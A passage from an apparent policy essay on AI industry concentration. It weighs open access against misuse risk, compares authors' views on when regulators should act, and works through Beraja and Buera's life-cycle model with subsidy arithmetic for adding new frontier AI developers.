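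Nearly all these proposals would give more people and organisations access to powerful AI or the means to build it. A model trained at a public computing centre could help someone design a biological weapon, and every additional developer is another target for thieves. A cloud company with a duty to serve everyone might have to accept a customer it distrusts.

Narechania and Sitaraman partly agree, since they suggest using bottlenecks in the AI supply chain to control misuse. Lawmakers could hold cloud companies or developers liable for what their customers do, or require users to have licences. They concede that this might raise barriers to entry. A cloud company could also use safety as an excuse to refuse a rival developer. One way to limit both dangers is to let cloud companies refuse customers only on grounds that a regulator has published, and to give refused customers a quick appeal.

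Some types of access are easier to revoke than others. A computing centre can monitor a project and stop it, and a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A government that pays for training could therefore require outside tests before anyone publishes the weights, with stricter tests for more capable models. This would keep some models from researchers, but the government could still support equal access to chips, make it easier to switch suppliers and review mergers.

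### When to act

**Acting early.** Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI models change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, and that its high costs and reliance on a few chip and cloud companies are easy to foresee. They cite the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, officials know too little to regulate it, and once they know enough, its makers are too powerful. Courts are a poor substitute for early regulation because they are slow, deal with one company at a time and make cases hard to win. In a case about pricing below cost, for example, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant was likely to recover its losses later.

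Goldstein and Salib would leave the market for AI models alone for now, because fast followers soon catch up with the leading models. They deliberately leave chips and cloud out of their analysis and accept that those markets look more concentrated. The two pairs of authors therefore disagree less than it seems, since the case for early action is strongest for cloud and the case for waiting is strongest for models.

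*The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) offers a mathematical model for thinking about timing. In the model, firms enter an industry small and with high costs. Each has a fixed chance per year of a breakthrough that makes it large and efficient, and a small firm can leave whenever its prospects no longer justify its expenses. Many firms enter, a few grow large, and most of the rest leave, until only large firms remain. The American car industry followed this pattern, with about two decades of heavy entry before the shake-out.

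The best policy depends on how much larger the winners become than other firms. If the difference is huge, small firms earn almost nothing from current sales and stay only for the chance of winning. In an invented example, a small developer spends $1 billion a year and has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a breakthrough. While there is no leader, success is worth $30 billion, so the chance is worth $1.5 billion a year and firms enter without help. Once there are two leaders, success is worth $12 billion, so the chance is worth $0.6 billion a year and firms leave. If the government wants a third leader, it has to pay each small firm at least $0.4 billion a year, but it can wait until the two leaders have emerged. If large and small firms have similar costs, they compete mainly through current sales, and a government that wants more firms has to subsidise them from the start.

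| Stage | Winners become vastly larger | Firms stay similar in size |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms are entering | No subsidy, but a believable promise to act later | Subsidise now if there are too few firms |
| Most small firms have left | Subsidise new challengers if there are too few large firms | Continue |

The promise may be hard to keep. Early investors know that a later subsidy will create another competitor and make winning less valuable. To keep them interested, the government may have to promise small firms more than the $0.4 billion minimum. When the time comes, it will be tempted to pay only the minimum. Beraja and Buera find that if investors expect this, the government has to start paying earlier. If the first large firm can block newcomers and antitrust law can't stop it, the government also has to be ready to act as soon as that firm appears, although a believable threat to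 act might be enough.

Beraja and Buera compared 155 digital and AI industries with carmaking. In the typical digital or AI industry, a firm at the 90th percentile of size was about 40 times as large as one at the 10th. The ratio for carmakers was 33 when that industry had the most firms. Beraja and Buera conclude that governments can wait longer before acting in most AI industries than they could have with cars. The comparison is rough because it measures carmakers by cars sold and the other firms by employees, and the top employment band runs from 251 to 10,000 people. Headcount can also understate the size of an AI laboratory, which can spend billions on chips with few staff.

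To apply the model, a government would need to know how much costs differ between leading developers and newcomers, whether the market would end up with too few firms, and whether cloud companies can block entry. Above all, it would need to know whether newcomers can still catch up after the leaders have pulled ahead. The basic model assumes that newcomers' chance of a breakthrough stays the same, but that might not be true if better AI models helped the leaders improve faster, as in Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop.

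In the example, five subsidised challengers, each with a 5 per cent chance of success a year, would take four years on average to produce a new leader, at a total cost of $8 billion. If the chance fell to 1 per cent, each firm would need $0.88 billion a year instead of $0.4 billion, the average wait would be 20 years, and the total cost would be $88 billion. A government that waits should therefore keep measuring how long followers take to match the leaders' models, including unreleased ones.
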